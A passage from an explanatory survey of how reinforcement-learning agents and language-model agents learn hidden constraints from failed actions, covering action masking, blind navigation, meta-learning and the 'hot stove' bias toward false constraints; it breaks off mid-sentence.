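Penalizing invalid actions worked only on the smallest map. On the 10 × 10 map, agents with a penalty took between 1.6% and 3.4% of their training to find the first reward, compared with 0.05% for agents with a mask. A heavier penalty didn't help. With a penalty of 1, agents on the smallest map selected no invalid units but also scored nothing, having learned to avoid the penalty before they found any reward.

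Agents trained with a mask can choose invalid actions once it is removed. The last column shows results for agents that Huang and Ontañón trained with a mask and tested without one. On the two largest maps, these agents selected squares without a usable unit at least 150 times in an episode of at most 200 steps. They still did much better than agents trained with penalties, but they had clearly not learned which units they could use.

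The policy gradient for a masked action's logit is zero. Huang and Ontañón give an example with four equally likely actions, one of them masked. After a reward of 1 for an unmasked action, the update raises that action's logit by 0.67, lowers the other two unmasked logits by 0.33 each and leaves the masked one unchanged. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) points out that training therefore penalizes a valid action that turns out badly more than an invalid one, which loses no probability. If the mask is later removed, the agent may prefer the invalid action.

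A neural network uses the same weights in many states, so an agent can apply what it learns in one state to similar ones. According to *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026), when an agent trains without a mask, updates from invalid actions in states it has visited also suppress those actions in states it hasn't reached yet, where they may be valid. For example, an agent that has often tried to harvest where there was nothing to harvest could be reluctant to do so when it finally reaches a field.

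In theory, a large enough penalty has the same effect as masking forbidden actions. *VAM* (2026), which trains language models to play chess, includes the list of permitted moves in the state and ends the attempt with a fixed penalty if the model picks any other move. As the penalty grows without limit, the best policy gives forbidden moves a probability of zero. But an agent reaches that policy only if training succeeds, and Huang and Ontañón's agents with the heaviest penalty never reached it.

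### Learning a mask from attempts

When a constraint is unknown or would take too much computation to determine in advance, nobody can supply a mask, so the agent has to learn it by trying actions. Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, argue that penalties are a poor tool for this because they mix information about whether an action is valid with information about its reward. In their model, an action's validity is fixed, so the agent can learn it from one attempt, whereas rewards are noisy and the agent has to average them over many attempts.

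In their model, every action in every state has d known features, φ(s, a), and an action is valid if the weighted sum φ(s, a)·u is positive. The agent doesn't know the d weights in u. Each time it tries an action, it observes the exact value of the sum, which gives it one linear equation for the weights. It keeps every u that fits its observations. If an action is valid under all of them, the agent can rely on it even without having tried it, and if an action is invalid under all of them, the agent can rule it out.

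An agent that never takes an action it could have ruled out makes at most d mistakes, where d is the number of unknown coefficients in the constraint. For example, a warehouse robot may be allowed to lift a box only if a weighted sum of the box's weight, its volume and a constant is positive. If the three coefficients in that sum are unknown, the robot will attempt at most three forbidden lifts, however many boxes there are.

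If the actions have nothing in common, d is as large as the number of actions and the agent has to try them one by one. An invalid action ends the episode, so in an episode of H steps, each mistake can reduce the total reward by up to H. Reboul and colleagues prove that an optimistic algorithm, which treats an action as valid until the evidence rules it out, loses at most H times the smaller of d and the number of episodes. In the worst case, no algorithm can improve on this by more than roughly a factor of four.

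In less extreme cases, optimism can be wasteful. Reboul and colleagues describe an agent in a room with many doors, only one of which leads straight to the best rewards. Most of the others may be invalid, but some lead to a long corridor that also gives high rewards, and the agent can test the same doors again at its far end. With H = 100, the agent loses 100 if it tries an invalid door at the start, while a wrong choice at the end of the corridor gives it the same information and still leaves it with 98 out of 100. The optimistic algorithm never takes the corridor because it values each untested door at 100 and the corridor at 99 at most. An algorithm that plans where to make its mistakes can do much better.

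The bound of d mistakes depends on very informative feedback. If a robot learns only that a lift was refused, it knows the sign of the sum but not its size, and the bound no longer follows. The model would not hold at all if a key sometimes jammed, because an agent could no longer draw a firm conclusion from a single failure.

### The Game of Hidden Rules

In *AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules*, Mathew, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that had to learn a rule from rejections alone. The game has a 6 × 6 board with nine pieces of various shapes and colours, and a bucket at each corner. At each move, the agent picks a piece and a bucket, and a hidden rule determines whether the game accepts the move. One rule, for example, assigns each colour to its own bucket, and another requires the agent to fill the buckets in clockwise order. The agent receives a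 reward of 0 for an accepted move and −1 for a denied one. A mask enforces the limits that are visible on the board by preventing the agent from picking empty squares, so the agent is penalised only for breaking the hidden rule.

Each agent was a transformer, the type of network that also underlies language models, and learned one rule over many episodes. Its input contained the current board, the six most recent accepted moves, and the boards on which it made them. The input left out denied moves, so the agent was in the same position as the agent without memory that pushes against a wall. Denials could change its behaviour only by changing its weights, as in the softmax example. The game is therefore a fairly pure test of learning during training.

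Mathew and colleagues compared two ways of presenting the board. The feature-centric encoding has one map of the board for each colour and each shape, and the agent picks a square. The object-centric encoding lists the pieces, each with its colour, shape and position, and the agent picks a piece. The table shows the median number of episodes, across five runs, that the agents needed before their average error rate over ten episodes fell to 25%.

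| Hidden rule | Feature-centric | Object-centric |
|---|---|---|
| Put each piece in the nearest bucket | 14 | 33 |
| Take the pieces in reading order | 62 | 74 |
| Put each colour in its own bucket | 426 | 17 |
| Fill the buckets in clockwise order | 3,592 | 53 |
| Take one piece of each colour in a fixed, repeating order | 17,353 | 2,114 |

(Mathew and colleagues also list a limit of 10,000 episodes per run, which the largest figure exceeds, so it is safer to rely on the ranking than on the exact number.)

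An agent can thus need 17 episodes or 426 to learn a rule from the same feedback, depending on how it perceives the board. With the feature-centric encoding, the agent has to learn separately for each square that a red piece there belongs in a certain bucket, whereas the object-centric encoding treats colour as a property of the piece the agent picks. Part of the object-centric agents' advantage may come from having fewer actions to choose from (36 rather than 144), which the experiment doesn't separate from the effect of the encoding.

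To test whether feature-centric agents had learned a rule or a set of habits, the researchers trained them with pieces on only half of the squares, in a chessboard pattern, and then tested them on the full board. Error rates rose from mostly 25–35% to mostly 55–75%. For the nearest-bucket rule, which these agents had learned fastest, errors exceeded 80%, compared with the 75% expected from guessing among the four buckets. The agents had apparently learned what to do on particular squares rather than learning that the nearest bucket is the right one.

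The object-centric agents faced a different test, with 16 pieces instead of nine. Their errors rose modestly for rules that assign a colour or shape to a bucket, and more for many rules about order. Because the tests differ, they don't show which encoding generalises better.

The researchers also examined how learning one rule affects learning a later one. One combined rule requires the agent to take the pieces in reading order and put each in the nearest bucket. Object-centric agents that had first learned these two parts separately mastered the combination in about a fifth of the moves untrained agents needed. Feature-centric agents gained little from the same preparation.

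Training on unrelated rules often slowed the learning of a new one. For a rule that combined colours with a clockwise order, feature-centric agents trained only on unrelated rules generally needed 1.2 to 1.8 times as many moves as untrained ones, and some object-centric agents needed more than three times as many. Agents persist with a strategy that earlier training made likely until penalties undo it. To counter this, the researchers raised the rate of random moves again at the start of each new rule, but it wasn't enough. They describe all their findings as exploratory because they made hundreds of comparisons with few runs each.

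These experiments show that agents can learn to avoid denied moves from penalties alone. Whether they also avoid new moves that break the same rule depends on the encoding and the rule. Nobody probed the networks to see whether they represent the rules internally, but the gains from learning the parts first are indirect evidence that they learned something reusable. The experiments also can't show whether an agent would respect a rule it had inferred, because breaking a rule in this game never benefits the agent.

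### An agent that forms its own variables

Internal representation is easier to see in a much smaller agent from 2019, which Ried and colleagues trained on 27 numbered objects with hidden mass, charge and size.

The agent makes each decision by a random walk through a network, from the node for the object to one of 18 predictions, three for each of the six experiments. The probability of following a link is its strength divided by the total strength of all links from the same node. Every link starts with a strength of 1, and a correct prediction strengthens the links that led to it. If a node has three links and one of them earns a reward of 1, the probability of following that link rises from 33% to 50%. A wrong prediction adds nothing, and links weaken only through gradual forgetting, which affects all of them. In the Game of Hidden Rules, by contrast, an agent gets a signal only when it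 fails.

Ried and colleagues compared two versions of an agent. The simple version links objects directly to predictions, so it can only memorise. It was right about 90% of the time after 10,000 rounds. In the other version, every path from an object to a prediction passes through one of nine intermediate nodes, which have no meaning at first. There are fewer of these nodes than objects, so different objects have to share them, and a node can come to stand for a property such as "heavy". This version needed five million rounds to reach a similar success rate.

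To find out whether the nodes had acquired such meanings, the researchers looked for groups of nodes in which each object had a strong link to exactly one node. Such a group behaves like a variable, with each node as one of its values. The researchers also checked which nodes predicted the results of the same experiments. Across 20 agents, this second method found 3.00 ± 0.32 variables, in line with the three that existed.

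The intermediate nodes helped when the researchers withheld feedback on one combination of object and experiment and then tested the agents on it. The simple agents guessed and were right a third of the time. The agents with intermediate nodes were right 69% of the time, with a large spread of 25 percentage points. If such an agent has learned from one experiment that an object is heavy, it can predict the result of another experiment that depends on mass.

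To help the agent, the designers set the number of intermediate nodes to nine, exactly enough for three variables with three values each. Preliminary tests suggested that extra nodes slow learning slightly, while too few make it much harder for the agent to form the variables. They also added a mechanism they call boredom, which makes the agent reject predictions about any experiment whose result it already predicts confidently for that object. Without this mechanism, the agent could have earned a reward in every round by repeating one correct prediction per object, and would have had no reason to find out anything else.

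## Inferring unseen obstacles from memory within one episode

The agents in the Game of Hidden Rules could learn from a denied move only through training. By contrast, Wijmans and colleagues (2023) tested blind navigation agents with fixed weights in unfamiliar houses, so anything an agent knew about a house's walls came from the current episode.

### Crossing a house without sight

The researchers used simulated copies of real houses, 483 for training and 18 for testing. An agent could move forward 25 cm, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. It succeeded if it stopped within 20 cm of the goal in at most 2,000 steps. Its inputs were its position and heading relative to the start, the position of the goal, its previous action, and its distance from the goal once that fell below half a metre. It had no camera, sense of touch or collision sensor.

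In training, the agents earned a reward for reaching the goal and for getting closer to it, with distance measured along the shortest walkable route. The reward therefore depended on where the walls were, but the agents did not receive it as an input, and it was not used in the tests.

The agent can detect a wall only when a forward step moves it less than 25 cm, so it has to remember its previous position and compare it with the current one. A failed step is much better evidence here than a failed key is in the chest game because, with noise-free sensors and perfectly reliable movement, a step never fell short by chance.

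The table compares the blind agents with two others. Path efficiency is the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken, averaged over all episodes, with failures counted as zero.

| Agent | Success | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Blind agent | 95.1% | 62.9% |
| Wall-following algorithm told the better direction | 100% | 46.0% |
| Agent with a depth camera | 94.0% | 83.0% |

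The wall-following algorithm heads straight for the goal and, when it hits a wall, follows the wall until it can get past. Its main difficulty is choosing between left and right, which the researchers removed by supplying the better direction. The blind agents took shorter routes without this help. They also spent most of each episode near a wall, although their reward favoured short routes. Staying near walls makes sense for an agent that has to find an opening it can't see.

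### What the agents keep in memory

An agent needs to remember only a step or two to detect a collision. To test whether the blind agents used more than that, the researchers limited the agents' memory to a set number of recent steps. Success was close to zero with only the current observation, and performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, in which an agent travels 89 m on average. The agents had not trained with a shortened memory, which may have exaggerated the effect. But agents that trained with a memory of 256 steps also did worse than those with no limit.

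The memory consists of 3,072 numbers inside a recurrent network, which passes an internal state from each step to the next. The classifier that recognised collisions with 98% accuracy used all of these numbers, but one limited to the ten most useful was still right 96% of the time. Plotted on a plane, the values of these ten numbers formed four groups, one for collisions, one for successful forward steps and two for turns, so the agents had in effect learned to detect collisions without a collision sensor.

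The researchers tested whether another agent could use this memory. They let one agent reach the goal, copied its final memory into a recipient with the same design, and placed the recipient at the original start. They had trained recipients separately to navigate with a copied memory. The recipients achieved a path efficiency of 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the agents that had explored the house.

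This 22-point gap overstates what the memory contributed, because recipients that started with an empty memory also did better than the original agents. This was partly because the comparison left out the 5% of episodes in which the original agent had failed. Their efficiency was about 72%, 13 points below that of recipients with a copied memory. That 13-point gain is still large, and recipients with a copied memory did just as well when going from the goal back to the start. They skipped most of the original agent's detours and sometimes cut through parts of a room that it had never entered.

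The researchers also trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from an agent's final memory. They scored each plan by dividing the area shared by the drawn and real free space by the total area the two covered. The average score was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% when the memory came from an untrained network moved along the same route. When an agent had walked along one side of a corridor, the plan often showed the opposite wall too. The drawing network had presumably learned in training that corridors have two sides, so some of the detail did not come from the agent's memory.

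The same test gave no clear result for agents that could see. Floor plans reconstructed from their memories overlapped slightly less with the real houses than those from an untrained network (40.1% against 42.9%), but the trained agents did better on a different accuracy measure. Wijmans and colleagues suspect that agents develop maps only when training offers no easier solution.

### Two agents that memorised their training

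The single-house agents had the same design as the successful ones, but they always reached the goal in their own house and never in a new one. In training, they did not follow walls, and their routes were 99% as efficient as the shortest possible, because they had already learned the way and did not need to infer anything.

However, the experiment changed two things at once. These agents trained in only one house, and they received their position in coordinates that stayed the same from episode to episode. The other agents' coordinates were reset at the starting point of each episode, so at first they could not recognize even a house they had trained in. An agent trained in one house with reset coordinates would have had to work out where it was, perhaps by bumping into walls. Nobody tested whether it would have learned a more general skill. Fixed coordinates also make the agents' failure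 in other houses unsurprising, since the same coordinates refer to a different place in each house.

Training in more than one environment may not be enough either. In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) trained an agent with memory on 128 mazes from a game, with the walls and goal hidden so that the agent saw only its own position. It solved 85% of these mazes, but in new mazes it did no better than moving at random throughout training.

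The agent could find walls by trying to move and checking whether the spot had moved. It could also use the pattern of blocked and free steps to recognise which of the 128 mazes it was in, and then follow a memorised route. Zisselman and colleagues conclude that it memorised routes, though they did not examine its memory as Wijmans and colleagues did with their blind agents. The two tasks also differ in that the blind agents knew where the goal was and trained in more environments. Only one number of hidden mazes was tested, so we can't say whether several thousand would have produced a different agent.

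### The environment as something to infer

The hidden-maze agent may have found a good solution to the problem that its training posed. To see why, it helps to know what the best possible agent would do. A Bayes-adaptive policy is the best policy for an agent that doesn't know which of several environments it is in. On the grid with the invisible wall, it can be found in four steps, assuming for simplicity that no step fails by chance:

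1. List the possible environments and their probabilities, which are 50% for the open grid and 25% each for the low and the high wall.
2. Add the agent's belief to its state. The agent is then not merely in the second cell of the bottom row, but in that cell with a 25% belief in a low wall.
3. Work out how each action would change both the cell and the belief. A step east from that cell either succeeds, which rules out the low wall, or fails, which proves it.
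4. Choose the actions with the highest expected total reward, including the reward that the agent can earn later by using what it has found out.

The best plan here is to walk straight east and, if that fails, go directly to the top row. This plan takes 3 steps without a low wall and 8 with one, averaging 4.25. An agent that tried the middle row after the first failure would need 9 steps with a low wall. The Bayes-adaptive agent can skip the middle row because every wall in this set that blocks the bottom row also blocks the middle one.

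That shortcut depends on the list in step 1. If a new grid had a wall across the bottom row alone, the agent would be certain of something false and take a longer detour than necessary. For an agent trained on 128 mazes, the list is those mazes. Each attempted step has two outcomes, so seven well-chosen attempts could single out one maze (2⁷ = 128). Recognising the maze and recalling the route is then close to the best policy for the training set, but it is useless in a maze that isn't on the list.

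Computing a Bayes-adaptive policy exactly is feasible only for the simplest problems, as Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues note in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021). They use the same framework to explain why agents fail in situations they haven't trained on, even when they can observe the full state. After limited training, an agent's experience is compatible with many environments. They model a new situation as a random draw from these environments, where the agent can't observe which one was drawn. They call this model an epistemic POMDP because the uncertainty comes from the agent's lack of knowledge. If the model assigns the right probability to each environment, a policy's average reward in the model equals its expected reward in new situations.

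### Why a perfect policy can repeat a wrong guess

Ghosh and colleagues illustrate the problem with a guessing game in which an agent sees a small picture of a piece of clothing and names its category. A correct guess ends the episode, while a wrong one gives a reward of −1 and the agent tries again with the same picture. The picture determines the answer, so the best policy in training is to name the right category on the first guess.

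An agent trained to classify pictures with DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a deep network, either guessed right immediately on a new picture or repeated the same wrong guess at every step. One variant of the agent guessed at random after a first mistake, and another worked down its list of categories from most to least likely. All three did equally well on the training pictures, but the original agent did worst on new ones.

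The difference is easy to calculate for a simple case. Suppose that, as far as the agent can tell from its training, a picture has a 64% chance of showing a shirt and a 36% chance of showing a coat, and that an episode ends after 20 guesses.

| Policy | Expected wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always guess "shirt" | 7.2 |
| Guess "shirt" 57% of the time and "coat" 43%, without memory | about 1 |
| Guess "shirt", then "coat" | 0.36 |

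The second row shows the best guessing proportions for an agent that has no memory but may keep guessing. If it names the right category with probability π, it needs 1/π guesses on average. To minimise the average over all categories, it should guess each one with probability proportional to the square root of that category's own probability. Here the square roots are 0.8 and 0.6, which give guessing probabilities of 57% and 43%. Ghosh and colleagues derive this rule and show that working down the list is the best policy overall. The right amount of randomness therefore depends on how uncertain the agent is. They prove that standard methods for making a policy more random, which ignore this uncertainty, can do arbitrarily badly.

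Memory probably would not have helped the DQN agent much, because an agent that always guesses right in training has no chance to learn what to do after a mistake. Zisselman and colleagues found something similar in their maze game with visible walls. Agents with memory solved 95% of the 200 training mazes and 54% of new ones, compared with 91% and 56% for agents without memory.

The best action in an unfamiliar situation may even be one that is never best in training. In an example from Ghosh and colleagues, a robot has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time, or read a map. The robot can learn to read the map perfectly in each training zoo, so with the usual training it learns to use the map and stop looking through the windows. In a new zoo it may misread the map, and if that happens more than 5% of the time, looking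 through the windows is the better choice.

Two methods try to restore this kind of caution. Ghosh and colleagues trained four policies on different, overlapping samples of the training levels and penalised them for disagreeing. Their combined policy keeps any action that at least one of the four favours, so its actions are more random when training leaves room for doubt. In the maze game, this raised success in new mazes from 56% to 66%.

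Zisselman and colleagues reached an 83% success rate by training exploration separately from reaching the goal. They trained one policy to visit as many different places as possible and ten others to reach the goal. In a new maze, the agent takes an action if at least six of the ten agree on it. Otherwise, it follows the exploration policy for a few steps. When the researchers replaced that policy with random moves, success fell to 62%. The exploration policy did almost as well in new mazes as in training (a drop of 1.7%, compared with 38.8% for agents trained to reach the goal), probably because a good way of exploring, such as keeping to the right-hand wall, works in any maze, while the route to the goal differs in each.

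### Training an agent to adapt

Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent to adapt. In the inner loop, the agent adapts to an environment it can't identify, usually through memory alone. In the outer loop, training adjusts the weights so that this adaptation earns more reward across many environments. The blind agents' training fits this description, although each episode took place in one house and the memory was reset afterwards. In other designs, the agent keeps its memory through several episodes in the same environment, so it can use one attempt to prepare for the next.

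The policy that earns the most reward on average across the training environments is the Bayes-adaptive policy for those environments, so successful training moves the agent towards it without the network having to calculate a belief. The training environments take the place of the list of possibilities. They therefore have to resemble the environments the agent will meet later, and there have to be enough of them that recognising each one is harder than inferring its obstacles.

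The agent must also have an incentive to find out. It may lack one even when exploring would increase its total reward across episodes. Suppose an agent spends two episodes in a building where a familiar route always gives a reward of 1, and one of four doors is unlocked and leads to a reward of 3. If the agent uses the first episode to find the unlocked door, earning nothing, and goes through it in the second, its total reward is 3, compared with 2 for taking the familiar route twice.

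Early in training, though, the agent hasn't learned to use what it finds. If it explores and then picks a door at random, it earns 0.75 on average, less than the familiar route gives, so training makes exploration less likely. Exploring is better only if the agent then chooses the right door more than two-thirds of the time, and it can practise that choice only after exploring. If exploration becomes rare too soon, the agent learns neither skill and keeps taking the familiar route. More training on the same total reward may not help, because neither exploring nor using what it finds raises the reward without the other. The separate exploration policy of Zisselman and colleagues avoids this problem because it receives its own reward for visiting new places, whether or not the visits prove useful.

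### Language models that learn from failed attempts

Language models may escape the trap more easily, because even before reinforcement learning they can make some use of what they read. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies meta-reinforcement learning to Qwen3-4B, a small open language model. The method, LaMer, gives the model up to three attempts at the same task from the same starting position. After a failed attempt, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong and what to try next, and the earlier attempts and reflections stay in its context.

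What distinguishes LaMer from ordinary training is how it credits an attempt. If gₙ is the reward earned in attempt n, the actions in that attempt are trained on

Gₙ = gₙ + γgₙ₊₁ + γ²gₙ₊₂ + …

with γ = 0.6. A first attempt that fails can therefore still receive credit if it helps the second one succeed. The training also rewards each reflection according to the attempt that follows it. For comparison, the researchers trained the same model with ordinary reinforcement learning, using 24 independent attempts at each task in place of eight series of three.

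The table shows results from the draft of *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2026) submitted to the ICLR conference. "Ordinary" refers to the best of four standard algorithms, which LaMer also uses for its updates.

| Task | Ordinary, first attempt | LaMer, first attempt | Ordinary, within three | LaMer, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 41.6% | 42.4% | 44.1% | 55.9% |
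| MineSweeper | 52.0% | 44.1% | 55.1% | 74.4% |
| Webshop (finding a product) | 73.4% | 67.8% | 75.2% | 89.1% |

The ordinary agents gained almost nothing from two extra attempts. They had learned one way of playing, and Jiang and colleagues report that their play in MineSweeper varied much less than the LaMer agent's. On the first attempt, the LaMer agent did worse than the ordinary agents in MineSweeper and Webshop, where part of the situation is hidden, but not in Sokoban, where the whole board is visible. This would be expected if the model had learned to give up some immediate success for information, though three games are too few to be sure.

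Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on γ. With γ = 0.6, a success counts as 1 on the first attempt, 0.6 on the second and 0.36 on the third, so LaMer scores 0.60 on MineSweeper and the ordinary agent scores 0.54. By the same calculation, the ordinary agent would score higher if γ were below about 0.36 or if the user allowed only one attempt.

The model had to be trained to make use of its failures, and writing reflections doesn't explain the gain by itself. Without training, the model solved 9.8% of MineSweeper boards within three attempts when it reflected between them, compared with 8.6% when it simply played.

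### Patterns that run through a series of tasks

LaMer repeats the same task, so an agent can succeed by remembering what failed. *LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) uses different tasks that share a hidden pattern. In one game, the agent plays ten rounds of guessing a number between 1 and 1,000, and after each guess it learns whether the number is higher or lower. The agent isn't told that the number always comes from the same set of three. Halving the range each time takes up to ten guesses per round, but an agent that has worked out the three numbers needs at most two. The pattern doesn't block any action, but the agent has to infer it from experience, much as it would a hidden constraint.

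The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which date from 2024 to early 2026, so newer models may do better. Without a hint, all three often solved each round as if it were the first. With a hint that a pattern might exist, they sometimes found it but didn't use it. In a variant with a range from 365 to 10,365, Gemini wrote before the tenth round that all previous numbers had been between 1,461 and 2,278. It then guessed 5,365, the middle of the full range, as it had before. A complete description of the pattern sometimes made results worse, because the models applied it too rigidly.

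Mittal and colleagues then trained two versions of Qwen3-8B, another small open model. They trained one on single rounds and the other on series of ten rounds with a shared pattern, rewarding the second for its total over the series. The table gives the average total over ten rounds, each worth at most 1. The last two columns show results with a pattern not used in training.

| Game | Untrained | Single rounds | Series | Single rounds, new pattern | Series, new pattern |
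|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number guessing | 2.23 | 3.36 | 5.78 | 4.03 | 6.11 |
| Mastermind | 4.32 | 5.12 | 7.13 | 3.48 | 4.29 |
| Hangman | 3.47 | 5.53 | 6.48 | 5.90 | 6.84 |
| Word ladder | 5.35 | 8.80 | 9.20 | 9.25 | 9.35 |
| Secretary | 4.58 | 7.07 | 7.60 | 4.43 | 4.31 |
| Wordle | 2.54 | 3.26 | 6.23 | 3.07 | 5.07 |

Training on series of rounds gave the best result in every game with familiar patterns. More importantly, the model improved during a series. In number guessing, its reward rose by 75% from the first round to the last, while the model trained on single rounds got 11% worse. With new patterns, the advantage was smaller but remained in five of the six games.

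The exception is the Secretary game, in which the agent sees 20 scored candidates one at a time and has to accept one, with no return to earlier candidates. In the training patterns, the best candidate came first, came second or was the only one to score above 0.6. In the new pattern, the scores kept rising, so the best candidate was always last. The model had apparently learned the specific training patterns, which didn't help when it had to wait for the last candidate.

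A model can improve over a series because it gathers better evidence or because it uses the evidence better. To separate the two, the researchers had one model play the opening rounds of number guessing and another take over with the full record. Using the model trained on series for the later rounds raised the reward in the later rounds by 13–30%, while using it for the opening rounds raised that same reward by only 1–17%. In this game, training mainly taught the model to act on evidence already in its context. The balance between gathering and using evidence differed in other games.

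The evidence that this skill carries over to new games is weaker. Models trained on series of rounds from three games earned on average 14% more in a fourth game than the untrained model did. But Mittal and colleagues did not compare them with a model trained on single rounds of the same three games, so some of the gain may come from playing each round better. In number guessing, the reward of the model trained on the other three games fell by 9% over the series. This is a smaller fall than the untrained model's 45%, but it is hardly a sign of learning from experience.

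In training, some models received only a success or failure signal after each round, while others always received the correct answer. The models given correct answers lost about half a point of total reward when tested without them, whereas those trained only on success or failure did well with or without them. An agent that will have to work with indirect feedback should therefore probably train on it, even when its designers could give it more information.

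## Constraints that are not there, or no longer there

A false constraint is a limit that an agent acts on although it does not exist or no longer holds. Bad luck can produce one, for example when a key jams three times in an ordinary lock and the agent concludes that the lock has changed. An agent can also apply a real rule too widely, or keep to one that has since disappeared. Such mistakes tend to last longer than the opposite mistake of thinking that a closed way is open. The argument for this asymmetry has four steps:

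1. An agent that wrongly believes a way is open will use it.
2. It then fails, which shows the agent its mistake.
3. An agent that wrongly believes a way is closed will stay away from it.
4. While it stays away, it gets no evidence that the way is open.

None of these steps always holds. An agent that knows a better option may never try the one it wrongly believes is open, though then the mistake does no harm. A single failure may be weak evidence, and an agent without memory learns nothing from it within the episode. An agent may also try an option it believes is closed, by accident or because it has run out of alternatives. It can also get evidence without trying that option, for example by inferring from other attempts that the rule doesn't apply. The strength of the asymmetry therefore depends on the agent and its environment.

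### Two mazes that change

In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton tested both mistakes in mazes that changed while the agents were learning. The agents observed only their own location, so they could notice a barrier only by failing to move. They earned a reward at the goal and then started again.

One of them, Dyna-Q, is a Q-learning agent that also plans. It keeps a model, a table of what happened when it last took each action in each location. After every real step, it takes ten simulated ones. In each, it picks a location and an action, looks up the result in the table and updates the action's value as though it had taken the step. Simulated steps quickly spread what it learns about a reward or an obstacle to the values of distant locations, but only real steps can correct the table.

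Sutton compared Dyna-Q with Dyna-Q+, which has an added incentive to explore, and with Dyna-AHC, which stores its policy separately from its value estimates. In the blocking maze, a short path led to the goal until Sutton closed it after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one. In the shortcut maze, the agents had 3,000 steps to learn a long path before Sutton opened a shorter one, leaving the long one open.

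| Agent | After the short path closes | After a shortcut opens |
|---|---|---|
| Dyna-AHC | Earns almost nothing for the next 2,000 steps | Keeps to the long path |
| Dyna-Q | Finds the new path after about 800 steps | Keeps to the long path |
| Dyna-Q+ | Finds the new path after about 800 steps | Finds the shortcut |

Dyna-AHC is an exception to the idea that failure corrects an agent's mistaken belief that a path is open. It ran into the barrier and still did not recover, probably because its policy had come to favor the old path so strongly that failures changed it too slowly, as in the softmax example.

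Dyna-Q's model of the blocking maze had two errors. It still contained the old path, which was now closed, and it lacked the new opening. Dyna-Q got past the second error, the false constraint, only because it had lost its one source of reward and was left wandering behind the barrier. In the shortcut maze, the long path still led to reward, so Dyna-Q was not forced to wander. A false constraint is hardest to correct in cases like this, where the agent already has an acceptable way around it.

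More planning doesn't help in the shortcut maze, because every simulated step towards the new opening uses the outdated entry in the table. Occasional random moves don't help much either. If an agent moves randomly one time in ten and has four possible directions, it takes a particular step against its preference 2.5% of the time. The probability of five such steps in a row is about one in a hundred million.

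### When to try a closed way again

Dyna-Q+ finds the shortcut because it adds a bonus to the reward of actions it hasn't tried for a long time. The bonus is κ√τ, where κ is a small constant and τ is the number of steps since the agent last took the action in the environment, rather than in planning. Planning carries the bonus back to earlier locations like any other reward, so the agent can travel a long way to test an action it hasn't tried recently.

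A short calculation gives the time between tests. Suppose the model predicts that a step into a closed way leaves the agent where it is, with no reward. If its location is worth V and the discount is γ, the step is worth κ√τ + γV. This exceeds V, the value of carrying on as usual, once

κ√τ > (1 − γ)V

With γ = 0.95, V = 0.6 and κ = 0.001, the agent tests the way again after 900 steps. Doubling κ shortens the wait to 225 steps. Both figures ignore the bonuses on other actions. If the way is still closed, τ returns to zero and the wait begins again.

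These tests reduce reward when nothing has changed. In the first 3,000 steps of the shortcut maze, before the maze changed, Dyna-Q+ learned the path faster than Dyna-Q but then collected reward at a slightly lower rate. In a maze that never changes, Dyna-Q+ will eventually do worse than Dyna-Q. Sutton suggests that a further learning process could adjust the bonus to how much the environment varies, but that process would also have to estimate change from experience.

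If we know how often a constraint changes, we can calculate how often the agent should test it. Suppose the agent in the first section's grid has found a low wall, and the wall has a 1% chance of disappearing permanently on each trip. Going over the top takes 7 steps. Testing the bottom row first takes 8 steps if the wall is still there and 3 if it has gone (with no random failures). A test risks one step to save four, so it saves steps on average within a single trip if the probability that the wall has gone is above 20%. The probability passes that threshold 23 trips after the last test.

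But an agent that finds the wall gone can use the short route on every later trip. If it has many trips ahead, it should check for the wall on about every seventh trip. An agent that considers only the present trip will keep obeying false constraints for too long, much as an agent rewarded for a single episode has little reason to explore for the next.

### The hot stove effect

Research on human decisions calls the same asymmetry the "hot stove effect", because people who burn themselves on a stove do not touch it again. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, used it to offer another explanation for why people and organisations seem averse to risk and change. These tendencies can come from learning to avoid whatever has gone badly, rather than from character. Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, likewise describe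 how people who avoid an option they wrongly think is bad do not get the information that would correct the belief.

*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2020) shows that the effect occurs even when the learner only tries an option less often after a bad start, rather than avoiding it completely. In Denrell's example, a learner tries an option twice, with payoffs drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the average of the two payoffs is positive, the learner tries the option ten more times, and otherwise only once more. It then averages all the payoffs it has observed.

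If the first average is +1, the ten new payoffs bring the expected final average down to 1/6. If the first average is −1, the single new payoff brings the expected final average up only to −2/3. Good and bad starts are equally likely, but bad starts affect the final average more. Across all learners, the expected final average is −0.141, and 58.7% end with a negative average, although the true value is zero. The bias grows as payoffs become more variable.

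Denrell proves that for any payoff distribution, the average of the samples is biased low whenever a better first sample leads to a larger second sample. The bias reverses if a worse first sample does so. An agent that investigates its failures more thoroughly than its successes would therefore tend to overrate its options, which may be the better error when false constraints are the main concern.

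Correct reasoning only partly removes the effect. Bayesian learners take the size of their sample into account, and their beliefs are right on average across all learners. But if they take more samples after a good start, and both the payoffs and the true values follow normal distributions, most of them still end up with too low an estimate. The minority who overestimate are further off, which balances the average. A false constraint is therefore not proof of faulty reasoning. As with warranted persistence, the judgment depends on whether another test was worth running given the evidence at the time.

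### Ruling out an action for good

Some agents are designed never to test again. Ameloot (2016), in *On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability*, describes an algorithm called A-learning for agents that have to avoid aversive signals, such as the signal that a robot has fallen into a pit. The agent doesn't observe the full state, only a set of features, such as "edge ahead" or "low battery". It works as follows:

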